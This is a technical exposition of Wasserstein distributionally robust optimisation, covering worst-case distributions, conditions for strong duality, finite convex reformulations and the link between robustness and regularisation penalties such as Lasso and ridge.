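The moves use 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, and the worst-case failure probability is (1 + 1 + 1/3)/4 = 7/12. The optimal multiplier is 1/3, at which the adversary is indifferent between moving the part at 3 and leaving it. This distribution has only four points, because two of the moves end at 0. The bound of N + 1 points is still the best possible, since one data point becomes two in the beam example with failure at z ≥ 1, with 70 per cent of the mass at 0 and 30 per cent at 1.

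According to Gao and Kleywegt, Wozabal had earlier obtained a bound of N + 3 points for compact spaces, and Owhadi and Scovel improved it to N + 2 for a wider class. These bounds guarantee that a worst-case distribution with few points exists, but an efficient way to find one came later. Chen and colleagues compute a nearly optimal distribution with N + 1 points when the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. They treat the problem as dividing a single transport budget among the examples, which avoids solving one large convex programme.

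### One perturbation per example

Because at most one example has to split, the distributional problem is close to an ordinary robust optimisation problem, in which the adversary chooses one new position z_i for each example:

maximise the average of f(z_i), subject to the average of d(ẑ_i, z_i)^p being at most ρ^p

The perturbations share one budget, whereas the usual adversarial examples for neural networks have a separate limit for each input. Every choice of positions gives a distribution in the Wasserstein ball, so the value of this problem never exceeds the worst-case expected loss. In the machine-parts example, the value is 0.5, while the worst-case expected loss is 7/12. After moving two parts, the adversary has a distance of 1 left, which is not enough to move a third one.

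Gao and Kleywegt reduce the error by replacing each example with K copies of weight 1/(NK), which the adversary can move separately. Rounding the fraction of the one split example to a multiple of 1/K affects a mass of at most 1/(NK). If v_K is the value with K copies, λ* > κ and |f(z) − f(z_0)| < L d(z, z_0)^p + M for some fixed z_0 and all z, then

v_K ≤ worst-case expected loss ≤ v_K + (LD + M)/(NK)

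The constant D bounds the transport cost of the moves and does not depend on K. With three copies of each machine part, the adversary can move exactly one third of the part at 3, so the approximation is exact. With many examples, a single copy of each may be accurate enough.

No copies are necessary if the loss is concave in z, the data space is convex and the transport cost is convex in the destination. If the adversary splits an example between two destinations, moving it whole to their weighted average does not increase the transport cost or reduce the loss. Allowing only one perturbation per example therefore gives the same value as the distributional problem. If the loss is also convex in the parameters w, training becomes a convex-concave saddle-point problem, for which standard algorithms exist.

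Suppose the loss is max(0, z − 1), all N examples are at 0, and p = 1. If each example can move only to a single point and Nρ > 1, the average loss is highest when one example moves to Nρ and the others stay at 0. The average loss is then ρ − 1/N. With N = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, this is 0.099, close to the supremum of 0.1, but all of it comes from one example at z = 100.

### Reading the worst case as a stress test

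A worst-case distribution can serve as a stress test because it pairs each training example with the perturbed version that contributes to the worst-case loss. Users can then check whether those perturbed examples are plausible. If the loss comes from a single example at an absurd distance, restricting the data space may help. For instance, if z cannot exceed 10 in the escaping-mass example, the adversary does best at ρ = 0.5 by moving 5 per cent of the mass to 10, which attains the worst-case loss of 0.45.

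The dual also measures how far any proposed stress test falls short. For a coupling within the budget, the gap between the dual value and the expected loss is

E[ φ_λ*(Ẑ) − f(Z) + λ* d(Ẑ, Z)^p ] + λ*( ρ^p − E[ d(Ẑ, Z)^p ] )

The left-hand term is the loss given up by choosing destinations that are not maximisers, and the right-hand term is the value of the unused budget. For the distributions in the first table, the unused budget is zero and the gap is q. If no worst-case distribution exists, a stress test with a small enough gap may work just as well.

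A worst-case distribution for one model can be easy for another. Suppose w estimates z with loss |z − w|, the data point is at 0 and p = 2. For w = 0, moving all the mass to ρ is a worst case, with an expected loss of ρ, but the estimate w = ρ has zero loss under that distribution. Putting half the mass at ρ and half at −ρ is also a worst case for w = 0, and no other estimate does better against it. This second distribution is least favourable, meaning that it maximises the smallest expected loss any w can achieve.

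Least-favourable distributions can need more points than worst-case distributions for a fixed model, as they do here. For a loss that is convex in n parameters and is the maximum of J concave functions of the data, Chen and colleagues prove that a least-favourable distribution exists with at most the smaller of N + n + 1 and JN points, and that this bound is tight. Counting constraints makes the additional n points plausible, because the distribution must also make the chosen w optimal. If the loss is smooth and w is unconstrained, this requires n derivatives to equal zero. For a model with few parameters, the distribution is still a short list of perturbed examples, but when n is large, the bound of N + n + 1 is no better than the earlier bound of JN.

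## Which conditions besides growth does the equality need?

The equality of the primal and dual values requires no continuity of the loss, not even upper semicontinuity, although a worst-case distribution may not exist without the latter. Let P̂ be the uniform distribution on [0, 1], and let the loss be 1 at rational numbers and 0 elsewhere, which makes it discontinuous everywhere. The nominal expected loss is 0. At any positive radius, rounding each point to enough decimal places stays within the budget and makes every point rational, which raises the expected loss to 1. The dual value is also 1, because every point has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so φ_λ equals 1 for every λ.

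The remaining conditions concern measurability, the radius, the transport cost and the shape of the ball.

### Measurability

The dual contains the expectation of φ_λ, so φ_λ must be measurable. This means that, for every number a, the set of starting points ẑ with φ_λ(ẑ) > a must be measurable. A starting point ẑ is in this set exactly when some destination z satisfies f(z) − λc(ẑ, z) > a, so the set is the projection onto the first coordinate of the set of pairs (ẑ, z) that satisfy this inequality. If f and c are Borel measurable, the set of pairs is Borel, but its projection may not be.

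This difficulty never arises for the cost d^p. For each fixed z, f(z) − λ d(ẑ, z)^p is continuous in ẑ, however irregular f is, so if it exceeds a at one ẑ, it also exceeds a at all nearby points. The set where φ_λ > a is therefore open, and φ_λ is Borel measurable.

With other costs, the penalised loss may not be Borel measurable. Let the data space consist of the intervals [0, 1] and [2, 3], with a loss of 0 on [0, 1] and 1 on [2, 3]. Choose a Borel set A of pairs (ẑ, z), with ẑ in [0, 1] and z in [2, 3], whose projection onto [0, 1] is not a Borel set. Let the cost be 0 for moves in A and for staying put, and 2 for all other moves. On [0, 1], the penalised loss φ_1 is then 1 on the projection of A and 0 elsewhere, so it is not Borel measurable. Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with I.I.D. Structure*,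 point out that the penalised loss is in general only universally measurable. For any given P̂, it therefore agrees with a Borel function except on a set of P̂-probability zero, which is enough to define its expectation.

The adversary must also be able to combine the best moves from all starting points into one coupling. A rule that assigns a destination to each starting point defines a coupling only if it is measurable, and measurable selection theorems guarantee that suitable rules exist. Zhang and colleagues need slightly less, because the adversary may choose at random among several acceptable destinations. They prove that the interchangeability principle holds for all the losses and costs they consider if and only if the relevant projections are measurable up to sets of P̂-probability zero and such random selections exist.

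Their proof groups the starting points into bands of width ε by the value of φ_λ. In the band from nε to (n + 1)ε, a destination is acceptable if its penalised value exceeds nε. A selection for each band gives a coupling, and joining these couplings gives one whose penalised value is within ε of φ_λ wherever φ_λ is finite. Where φ_λ is infinite, a destination is acceptable if its penalised value exceeds some large number M.

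The equality can fail without measurable selections, as an artificial example shows. The data space has two parts: the interval [0, 1] with its Borel sets, and a copy of the interval in which every subset is measurable. P̂ is uniform on the original interval, and the loss is 0 there and 1 on the copy. Moving a point to its own copy has zero cost, and every other move has infinite cost. The adversary can raise the loss to 1 at each starting point at zero cost, so the dual value is 1. But a finite-cost coupling that moved a positive amount of mass would define a non-zero measure on all subsets of the interval that gives every single point measure zero. If the continuum hypothesis holds, no such measure exists, so the adversary cannot move any mass and the worst-case expected loss is 0.

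On a Polish space, classical theorems provide the measurable projections and selections, so the interchangeability principle holds for every measurable loss, measurable cost and Borel nominal distribution. Zhang and colleagues extend this result to Suslin spaces, which are continuous images of Borel subsets of Polish spaces.

They also give a more elementary argument for the cost d^p. Nearby starting points can share a destination, since their transport costs to it are almost equal. If P̂ is tight, meaning that a compact set contains all but an arbitrarily small part of its mass, finitely many small balls cover that set. The adversary then needs only one destination for each ball and can leave the remaining mass in place. This argument doesn't require the data space to be complete or separable.

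The dual formula holds at every positive radius if and only if the interchangeability principle holds. The worst-case loss V(t) with transport budget t and its transform V*(λ) determine each other. So if the formula still gives the correct V(t) for every t > 0 when E_P̂[φ_λ] replaces V*(λ), then E_P̂[φ_λ] = V*(λ) for every λ > 0. At a single radius, agreement at one optimal multiplier is enough, so the dual value there may be correct even if the principle fails at other multipliers.

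### A radius above zero

In the earlier counterexample, all the data are at 0, and the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. The worst-case loss V is therefore 0 at radius zero and 1 at every positive radius. The dual value is 1 at every radius, including zero, because φ_λ(0) = 1 for every λ. Zhang and colleagues explain the discrepancy by the fact that the dual value is continuous in the radius at zero, whereas V may jump there. At radius zero the dual gives the limit of V(t) as t falls to 0, which can exceed V(0).

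For a 0-1 loss, the size of the jump is the share of the nominal mass that lies on the boundary of the failure region without counting as a failure. Arbitrarily small moves turn all of this mass into failures.

Zhang and colleagues give a sufficient condition that rules out a jump. Suppose there is a continuous, concave and non-negative function g with g(0) = 0 such that

f(z) − f(ẑ) ≤ g(c(ẑ, z))

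for P̂-almost every starting point ẑ and every z that the adversary can reach from it at finite cost. For any distribution within a small budget t, some coupling has an average cost of at most 2t. Averaging the inequality over this coupling and applying Jensen's inequality to g shows that the expected loss is at most E_P̂[f] + g(2t), which tends to the nominal loss as t falls to 0.

If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the function g(c) = L c^(1/p) satisfies the condition. Jumps in the loss away from the data don't violate it. In the beam example, where the data point is at 0 and the loss jumps from 0 to 1 beyond z = 1, g(c) = min(c, 1) satisfies the condition. The counterexample fails the condition because the loss rises by 1 at arbitrarily small transport cost.

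The condition is not necessary. If P̂ is a standard normal distribution, f(z) = z² and p = 2, moving ẑ by s raises the loss by 2ẑs + s². For fixed s > 0, this increase has no upper bound as ẑ varies, so no function g satisfies the condition. Yet the worst-case loss is (1 + ρ)², which tends to the nominal loss of 1 as ρ falls to 0.

### Costs other than powers of a distance

In the theorem by Zhang and colleagues, the transport cost need not be symmetric or satisfy a triangle inequality. Suppose all the data are at 0, and moving mass along the real line costs 1 per unit of distance upwards and 4 downwards. This cost suits sensor data when the true value is more likely to lie above the reading than below it. With budget t, the worst case is t for the loss f(z) = z but only t/4 for f(z) = −z. The dual gives the same values, since φ_λ(0) is finite for λ ≥ 1 with the first loss and for λ ≥ 1/4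 with the second.

Leaving the data unmoved has zero cost, so the adversary has a plan that costs less than any positive budget. If the smallest possible average cost were 1 instead, a budget of exactly 1 would leave no slack, and the primal and dual values could differ there, as they can at radius zero. Moves between different points may also have zero cost. If the cost does not depend on one coordinate of the data, the adversary can change that coordinate arbitrarily, even with a budget of zero.

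An infinite cost forbids a move altogether. Consider a classification problem in which each example consists of features x and a label y, and let the cost be

c((x̂, ŷ), (x, y)) = ‖x − x̂‖^p if y = ŷ, and ∞ otherwise

If the transport cost is infinite whenever the label changes, a coupling with finite average cost changes labels with probability zero, so every distribution in the ball has the same proportions of labels as the data. The maximisation in the penalised loss then runs only over features, with the label fixed at ŷ, and the growth of the loss matters only along moves with finite cost. The regression examples in which the adversary could move the features but not the response used a cost of this kind.

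The worst case can depend considerably on whether label changes are forbidden or just have a finite transport cost. Suppose a classifier predicts +1 for x > 0 and −1 otherwise, and the only example is at x = 2 with label +1. Let p = 1 and the budget be 0.5. If labels cannot change, the adversary must move mass from 2 to 0 to cause an error, so the worst-case error rate is 0.5/2 = 0.25. If changing a label has transport cost 1, the adversary does better to use the whole budget on labels, which gives an error rate of 0.5.

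At λ = 0, the penalty for a forbidden move is zero times infinity. Zhang and colleagues define this product as infinity, which keeps such moves forbidden. If it were 0, the dual would have the same infimum but might not attain it. For example, if every training label is +1 and the loss is 1 for the label −1 and 0 for the label +1, the dual objective is λt for λ > 0 and its infimum is 0. Under the convention, the objective is also 0 at λ = 0, so the infimum is attained. If the product were 0, forbidden moves would be free at λ = 0 and the objective there would be 1.

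### Order infinity

The Wasserstein distance of order infinity, W_∞(P̂, P), is the infimum, over couplings, of the largest distance that any part of the mass travels, ignoring parts of total mass zero. On a Polish space, the worst-case expected loss is

sup { E_P[f(Z)] : W_∞(P̂, P) ≤ ρ } = E_P̂[ sup { f(z) : d(Ẑ, z) ≤ ρ } ]

For an empirical distribution, this average of local worst cases is the quantity that adversarial training of neural networks seeks to minimise.

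No multiplier appears because the starting points do not share a budget. Each can move up to ρ, however far the others move. The formula also follows from the general theorem if the cost is 0 for moves of length at most ρ and infinite for longer ones. A coupling then has finite average cost only if it moves no mass further than ρ, in which case its cost is 0. For any positive budget t, the dual objective is therefore λt plus the right-hand side of the formula, and λ = 0 is optimal.

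In the earlier 0-1 example, half the mass is at 0, half is at 1, and errors occur for z ≥ 2. The order-infinity worst case is 0 for ρ < 1, 0.5 for 1 ≤ ρ < 2, and 1 for ρ ≥ 2. At ρ = 1, the order-1 worst case is higher, at 0.75, because order 1 limits only the average distance moved, so some of the mass at 0 can reach 2. The order-infinity value at ρ = 1 also assumes that the ball includes distributions at distance exactly 1. If it doesn't, the worst case is 0. For finite orders, including or excluding the ball's boundary never changes the worst case at a positive radius.

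Zhang and colleagues prove the formula for the ball with strict inequality, W_∞ < ρ, using only a suitable version of the interchangeability principle. For the ball W_∞ ≤ ρ, they also need a Polish space and a continuous, finite cost. These assumptions ensure that some coupling has no move longer than ρ whenever there are couplings whose longest moves come arbitrarily close to ρ.

Otherwise the equality can fail, as their counterexample shows. The nominal distribution is uniform on the left edge of a unit square, and the loss is 1 on the right edge and 0 elsewhere. The transport cost from height a on the left edge to height b on the right is 101 + |a − b| if the heights differ and 102 if they are the same. Every move to the right edge has a transport cost above 101, so at radius 101 the formula gives 0. But the adversary can divide the left edge into short segments and swap neighbouring ones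 on the way across, which carries all the mass to the right edge with a largest cost only slightly above 101. The infimum of the largest cost is therefore 101, so the uniform distribution on the right edge belongs to the ball and the worst case is 1.

The growth rate κ doesn't matter for order infinity, because mass can move a distance of at most ρ. If all the data are at 0, the worst case of the loss e^z is e^ρ for order infinity and infinite for every finite order. Zhang and colleagues find the same contrast for the entropic risk of a portfolio, (1/θ) log E[exp(θ b·Z)], where Z holds the losses of the assets, b the portfolio weights and θ > 0 the degree of risk aversion. For order infinity, the worst case exceeds the nominal risk by ρ times the dual norm of b, while for every finite order it is infinite if b ≠ 0.

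### Independent draws from one distribution

A loss sometimes depends on k independent random quantities with the same distribution, such as the disturbances to a control system at successive times. Kharitenko and colleagues let the adversary choose this common distribution P from a Wasserstein ball, but require the k draws to remain independent.

Requiring the draws to be independent breaks the concavity step in the proof of strong duality, because a mixture of two joint distributions with independent draws may not itself have independent draws. For example, two coins that always land heads are independent, and so are two that always land tails. An equal mixture of these cases gives two coins that each land heads half the time but always match, so they are dependent.

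The worst-case loss can even be convex in the budget. One example has two independent draws from P, p = 2, all the data at 0 and the loss z_1²z_2². The expected loss is then the square of the second moment of P, so the worst case with budget t is t². No straight line stays above this graph for all t, so a dual with a single multiplier would be infinite. Kharitenko and colleagues prove that the worst case is finite whenever the loss is at most a constant times the product of the terms 1 + c(z_0, z_i) over the k draws, for some fixed point z_0. This condition allows faster growth than the usual test on the space of sequences.

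Dropping the independence requirement is a simple way to recover a dual. All the permitted joint distributions lie in an ordinary ball around the joint distribution of k independent draws from P̂, with budget kt. The duality theorem applies to this larger ball, but the resulting bound may be too high. Kharitenko and colleagues illustrate this with the loss ½(z_1 − z_2)², again with all the data at 0 and squared distance as the cost. For independent draws from the same distribution P, the expected loss is the variance of P, so the worst case is t. The larger ball also allows z_1 = √t and z_2 = −√t with certainty, which raises the worst case to 2t.

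To reduce the gap, they construct a sequence of convex problems, each of which has strong duality and gives an upper bound no higher than the one before. These bounds converge to the true worst case if the loss is concave. They also report earlier results for draws whose distributions may differ, each with its own Wasserstein ball. In that setting, strong duality holds if the loss is a sum or a product of terms that each depend on one draw.

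### Conditional averages

Another restriction fixes averages at the destination. Split each data point into a part v and a number u, and require that the mass starting from any given v̂ has an average u equal to some prescribed value h(v̂). Blanchet and colleagues proposed this constraint in 2025 as part of a framework that covers both Wasserstein balls and balls in divergences. Mixing two plans that satisfy it gives another that does, so the worst-case loss remains concave in the budget. But the dual now needs a price for each of the prescribed averages as well as for transport. In addition to λ, it minimises over a function ψ:

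inf over λ ≥ 0 and ψ of { λt + E[ sup over (v, u) of { f(v, u) − ψ(V̂)(u − h(V̂)) − λc } ] }

where c is the transport cost from the starting point to (v, u). Blanchet and colleagues proved that this equals the worst-case loss for h = 1 and bounded continuous ψ, assuming a compact data space, an upper semicontinuous loss and a lower semicontinuous cost. They conjectured that the result fails without compactness.

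Chen, Roth and Royset (2026), in *Perturbation Duality for Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that the conjecture is true as stated, but that other conditions can replace compactness. Their counterexample has two real variables, v and u ≥ 0, and the loss is v(u − 1). The nominal distribution of v is unbounded above, and u starts at 1. The adversary cannot change v but may change u freely, provided that u still averages 1 for each nominal value v̂. The expected loss is therefore always 0. The dual allows only bounded functions ψ, and any such ψ is smaller than v̂ for some of the data. There, (v̂ − ψ(v̂))(u − 1) grows without limit as u increases, so the dual value is infinite. Choosing ψ(v) = v would make this expression zero and close the gap, but that function is unbounded.

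Instead of compactness, Chen and colleagues assume that the loss is bounded above, that the cost is bounded below and that the constraints leave some slack. The slack condition requires three plans, each with an expected loss above minus infinity. The first satisfies the prescribed averages while using strictly less than the budget. The other two stay within the budget, but at almost every v̂ one exceeds the averages and the other falls below them by at least some fixed amount. The proof takes a plan that violates the constraints slightly and corrects it by mixing in a little of these plans, which changes the expected loss only slightly.

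If the constraint on the averages has no slack, duality can fail much as it can for an ordinary ball at radius zero. Suppose u lies in [0, 1], all the mass starts at 0, and the average of u must be 1. The transport cost is the squared distance, and the budget is slightly above 1. The loss is 1 for u < 1 and 0 for u = 1. The only permitted plan moves all the mass to 1, so the worst case is 0. The dual value is 1, because values of u just below 1 almost satisfy the constraint and have a loss of 1. If the range of u extends slightly beyond 1, the adversary can put nearly all the mass just below 1 and balance it with a little above 1, so the worst case is also 1.

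These assumptions establish the equality for a dual that still contains a supremum over plans. To replace that supremum with a separate maximisation at each starting point, with bounded continuous ψ, Chen and colleagues also assume an upper semicontinuous loss, a lower semicontinuous cost, a bounded range for u and a Euclidean space for v. The upper bound on the loss excludes the squared loss on an unbounded space, which an ordinary W_2 ball can handle.

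### Causal transport

In many decision problems, one observes features x and chooses an action before learning the outcome y. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses causal transport plans for such problems. Under a causal plan, the new features are independent of the original outcome ŷ given the original features x̂, so the adversary cannot use the outcome to decide how to change the features.

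Suppose that x̂ is always 0, that ŷ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the forecast of y is simply x. The loss is |y − x|, p = 2, and the adversary cannot change outcomes. Without the causal restriction, the adversary moves x down when ŷ = 1 and up when ŷ = −1, which gives a worst-case expected loss of 1 + ρ. Under the restriction, x must have the same distribution for both outcomes, so the average loss at a given x is the larger of 1 and |x|. The worst-case expected loss is then 1 + ρ²/4 for ρ up to 2. At ρ = 0.5, it is 1.5 without the restriction and 1.0625 with it.

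Causal plans from a fixed P̂ remain causal when mixed, so the concavity argument survives. The maximisation at each starting point has to change, however, because all outcomes with the same x̂ must share the choice of x. For an empirical P̂, carrying this through the Legendre-transform proof replaces the expectation of φ_λ with

E over x̂ of [ sup over x of E over ŷ given x̂ of [ sup over y of { f(x, y) − λc } ] ]

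If every training example has different features, x̂ determines ŷ. Every plan is then causal, and the restriction has no effect.

Zhang and Wang prove strong duality for a related ball that adds an entropy term to the transport cost, so that the adversary must spread mass continuously. Their dual has the same nested order, but replaces the two suprema with logarithms of averaged exponentials. Because of the entropy term, leaving the data in place no longer has zero cost, and the ball is empty if the radius is too small. The theorem therefore requires a non-negative adjusted budget, and also assumes that the constraint on the adversary is binding.

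A light-tail condition replaces the growth-rate condition and requires the averaged exponentials to be finite for some λ > 0. If they are, the primal and dual values are equal and finite; otherwise both are infinite. The condition still compares the loss with the transport cost, because the averages weight a move of length s in proportion to exp(−s^p/ε), where ε is the strength of the entropy term. If the loss grows like L‖y‖^p in the outcome y, the average over changes to y is finite for λ > L.

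## When does the dual become a finite convex program?

For N training examples, strong duality turns the worst-case expected loss into

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ^p + (1/N) Σ φ_λ(ẑ_i) }

The dual removes the search over distributions, but computing each φ_λ(ẑ_i) still requires maximising over z. How hard that is depends on the loss, the transport cost and the support, which is the set of data points the adversary may use.

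An equivalent problem has an extra unknown s_i for each example, which acts as an upper bound on φ_λ(ẑ_i). One minimises λρ^p + (1/N) Σ s_i subject to

f(z) − λ d(ẑ_i, z)^p ≤ s_i for every i and every z in the support

The problem has N + 1 unknowns, and every constraint is linear in them, so it is convex whatever the shape of f. If the loss is also convex in the parameters w, training becomes a single convex minimisation over w, λ and the s_i.

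The dual is hard to solve because every point z in the support adds a constraint for each of the N examples. A support with M points gives NM constraints, which may be manageable. A grid over a continuous support soon becomes too large, since ten values in each of 20 coordinates make 10²⁰ points. A standard solver needs a finite program, in which a few constraints per example replace the infinitely many.

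### Losses with affine pieces

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, derive a finite convex program for p = 1 and losses that are the maximum of K affine functions, a_k·z + b_k. The absolute error of a linear regression and the hinge loss of a linear classifier both have K = 2. They measure distance with a norm on R^m and assume that the support is a polyhedron defined by J linear inequalities, Cz ≤ g.

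A maximum is at most s_i exactly when every piece is, so each example has K conditions:

sup over z with Cz ≤ g of { a_k·z + b_k − λ‖z − ẑ_i‖ } ≤ s_i

Each supremum is a concave maximisation with linear constraints, which has an exact dual of its own. Put a price on each of the J inequalities and collect the prices in a vector γ ≥ 0. Inside the support γ·(g − Cz) is never negative, so adding it to the objective and then ignoring the support gives an upper bound. With z = ẑ_i + v, this bound is

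a_k·ẑ_i + b_k + γ·(g − Cẑ_i) + sup over v of { (a_k − Cᵀγ)·v − λ‖v‖ }

The dual norm ‖u‖_* is the largest value of u·v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1. The last supremum is therefore 0 if ‖a_k − Cᵀγ‖_* ≤ λ and infinite otherwise. The best choice of γ makes the bound exact, and the worst-case expected loss is the minimum of λρ + (1/N) Σ s_i subject to

- a_k·ẑ_i + b_k + γ_ik·(g − Cẑ_i) ≤ s_i
- ‖a_k − Cᵀγ_ik‖_* ≤ λ
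- γ_ik ≥ 0

for every example i and piece k.

The program has 1 + N + NKJ variables, NK linear inequalities, NK norm constraints and NKJ sign constraints. If the transport cost uses the 1-norm (the sum of absolute coordinates) or the max-norm (the largest absolute coordinate), the norm constraints also become linear, so the program is a linear program. With Euclidean distance it is a second-order cone program, which is still convex. For 1,000 examples, each with 50 coordinates between 0 and 1, and a loss with two pieces, J is 100 and the program has 201,001 variables.

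The program can be tested on the earlier loss max(0, z − 1), with one data point at 0, ρ = 0.5 and support z ≤ 10. The flat piece requires only s ≥ 0. The sloping piece requires 10γ − 1 ≤ s and |1 − γ| ≤ λ. For λ ≤ 1 the smallest permitted γ is 1 − λ, so the program reduces to minimising 0.5λ + max(0, 9 − 10λ). The minimum is 0.45, at λ = 0.9, which matches the worst case found earlier.

If the slopes a_k and intercepts b_k depend linearly on w, the constraints remain convex in all the unknowns together, so the same program also finds the best w.

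### Concave pieces

The derivation extends to pieces f_k that are concave rather than affine, on any closed convex support. The transport penalty λ‖z − ẑ_i‖ is the maximum of v·(z − ẑ_i) over all v with ‖v‖_* ≤ λ. The inner problem is therefore a supremum over z of a minimum over v, and because f_k is concave, a minimax theorem allows the two to change places:

min over ‖v‖_* ≤ λ of { v·ẑ_i + sup over z of { f_k(z) − v·z } }

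The supremum on the right no longer involves ẑ_i or λ. It is the conjugate of −f_k, evaluated at −v, and has an explicit formula for many common functions. The infinitely many constraints then reduce to finitely many, with one vector v for each example and piece. If a piece is not concave, the exchange still gives an upper bound. Chen and colleagues report that Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann later extended the finite program to general convex transport costs, which include ‖z − ẑ‖^p for p > 1.

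The size of the program depends on the number of pieces, which can be large even for a simple loss. A sum of 20 terms, each the maximum of two affine functions, is a maximum of 2²⁰ affine functions, or about a million. But if the transport cost is also a sum over the same 20 components, the inner maximisation splits into 20 separate ones, and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn obtain an exact program with 40 pieces per example.

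Two-stage problems do not always allow such a shortcut. In these problems, a planner decides now and corrects the decision after learning z. The loss is the minimum cost of that correction, which is the optimal value of a linear program. If z affects only the prices in the linear program, the loss is concave in z and one piece is enough. If z affects the quantities that the correction must supply, the loss has one affine piece for each vertex of a polytope, and the number of vertices can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

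The robust problem can nevertheless be easier than its non-robust counterpart. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that computing the expectation of max(0, a·z + b) under the uniform distribution on a cube is #P-hard, which makes an efficient exact algorithm very unlikely. But the worst-case expectation over a Wasserstein ball around N samples from that distribution can be computed by solving a linear program of modest size, and the computational effort doesn't grow with the radius.

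### When the worst case is a penalty

For p = 1 and a convex loss f on all of R^m, the dual has a closed-form solution. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of f, the smallest number such that f changes by at most L per unit of distance.

If λ ≥ L, no move gains more than it costs, so φ_λ(ẑ) = f(ẑ). If λ < L, there are points a and b with f(b) − f(a) > λ‖b − a‖. The slope of a convex function along the ray from a through b can't fall beyond b, so f keeps rising there by more than λ per unit of distance. An adversary who starts from any ẑ can travel out along that ray, and φ_λ(ẑ) is infinite. The dual therefore minimises λρ plus the average loss over λ ≥ L, which gives

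worst-case expected loss = average loss + Lρ

For a linear model with fixed labels, L = ‖w‖_* for the absolute error |y − w·x|, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y w·x) and the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). Each loss changes by at most 1 per unit change in w·x, and w·x changes by at most ‖w‖_* per unit of distance in x.

Squared error is not Lipschitz and needs p = 2. Let r_i = y_i − w·x_i be the residual of example i. Moving the features by a distance s can raise |r_i| by up to ‖w‖_* s. The calculation used for the one-dimensional squared loss then gives φ_λ = λr_i²/(λ − ‖w‖_*²) for λ > ‖w‖_*², and minimising over λ gives the last row of the table.

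| Loss, with labels fixed | Order p | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | any p ≥ 1 | mean absolute error + ρ‖w‖_* |
| Hinge | 1 | mean hinge loss + ρ‖w‖_* |
| Logistic | 1 | mean logistic loss + ρ‖w‖_* |
| Squared error | 2 | (root mean squared error + ρ‖w‖_*)² |

The norm that measures moves in feature space determines the penalty. If moves are measured by the max-norm, the penalty is its dual, the 1-norm. The Lasso uses the same penalty, which tends to set some coefficients exactly to zero. If moves are measured by Euclidean distance, the penalty is the Euclidean norm. For w = (3, 4), ρ = 0.1 and a root mean squared error of 1, the worst-case squared error is 1.7² = 2.89 with the max-norm and 1.5² = 2.25 with Euclidean distance.

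Minimising the squared-error expression is the same as minimising its square root. With the 1-norm penalty, this is the square-root Lasso. With the Euclidean penalty, it is close to ridge regression, which adds c‖w‖² to the mean squared error. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that a robust solution with w ≠ 0 and a non-zero error also solves ridge regression, with c equal to ρ times the root mean squared error divided by ‖w‖. The two methods therefore produce the same models, but at different values of ρ and c.

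These identities have precursors in ordinary robust optimisation. In *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017) credit the first to El Ghaoui and Lebret, who bounded the sum of squared perturbations to a regression data set and recovered a form of Tikhonov regularisation, the family that includes ridge regression. Xu and co-authors obtained the Lasso by bounding the perturbation of each feature separately. In the distributional version, the classical penalties appear as the transport cost of changing labels tends to infinity.

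Suppose the transport cost is the distance moved in x, plus a finite amount b if the label is flipped. For logistic regression with p = 1, flipping the label of example i raises its loss by its margin y_i w·x_i. For λ ≥ ‖w‖_*, the penalised loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus a correction, max(0, y_i w·x_i − λb), so the adversary flips the examples that the model classifies correctly with the most confidence. The dual is still a finite convex program, but the optimal λ may now exceed ‖w‖_*, because a larger λ can stop flips from raising the penalised loss.

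A penalty may also leave the optimal decision unchanged. In the newsvendor problem, cost changes with demand at a rate set by the prices of leftover and missing stock, whatever the size of the order. If demand can be any real number and p = 1, the term Lρ is the same for all orders, so the robust problem has the same optimal order as the ordinary one. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that this could explain why ordinary sample averages do surprisingly well in such problems.

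In their portfolio example, an investor divides capital among m assets with non-negative weights w and minimises the expected loss plus a multiple of the conditional value-at-risk. If returns can be any real numbers, the robust problem adds a penalty equal to a constant times ρ‖w‖_*. With Euclidean distance, equal weights minimise this penalty, so the robust portfolio approaches equal weights as the radius grows. With the max-norm, the penalty involves the 1-norm of w, which is 1 for every portfolio, so the radius doesn't affect which portfolio is optimal.

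### When the penalty is only a bound

For any loss with Lipschitz constant L, convex or not, the average loss plus Lρ is still an upper bound on the worst case for every support and every Wasserstein order, but it may not be exact.

The penalty formula can exceed the true worst case when the support is restricted. In the test case above, the worst case with z ≤ 10 was 0.45, while the formula gives 0.5. The same can happen when the loss is not convex. For example, the loss min(|z|, 1) has L = 1. If all the data are at z = 5, the loss is at its maximum, so the worst case is 1, but the formula gives 1 + ρ.

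Huang, Li and Mao (2025), in *When Wasserstein DRO Reduces Exactly*, study a condition that makes the penalty exact at every order. The condition is that, from every point and for every s > 0, some move of length at most s raises the loss by Ls. The adversary can then shift each example by ρ and raise the average loss by Lρ, which is the largest increase possible by the upper bound. A convex loss meets the condition exactly when it is a maximum of affine functions whose gradients all have dual norm L, as the absolute error is. The hinge loss fails the condition because it is flat on one side. Its penalty is exact for p = 1 but generally not for p > 1, as the earlier comparison of orders showed for the similar loss max(0, z − 1).

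Some non-convex losses qualify too. If distance is the 1-norm, increasing z_1 by s always raises the loss z_1 + sin z_2 by s, and no move of length s raises it more. Huang and colleagues also offer an example with Euclidean distance, equivalent to (2|z_2| − |z_1|)/√5, but it doesn't satisfy their condition. Its slope is 1 near most points, yet a move of length s from the origin raises it by at most 2s/√5.

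Their main result covers not only expected losses but every monotone risk measure, meaning one that never falls when all losses rise. Under the same condition, the worst-case risk over a ball in R^m equals the worst-case risk over a one-dimensional ball of radius Lρ around the distribution of the loss f(Ẑ). The adversary then only has to move N numbers along a line, however many coordinates the data have. For the reduction to hold for every nominal distribution and radius, the condition is also necessary, even if the risk measure is a single quantile of the loss below the maximum. For the mean with p = 1, however, convexity is enough.

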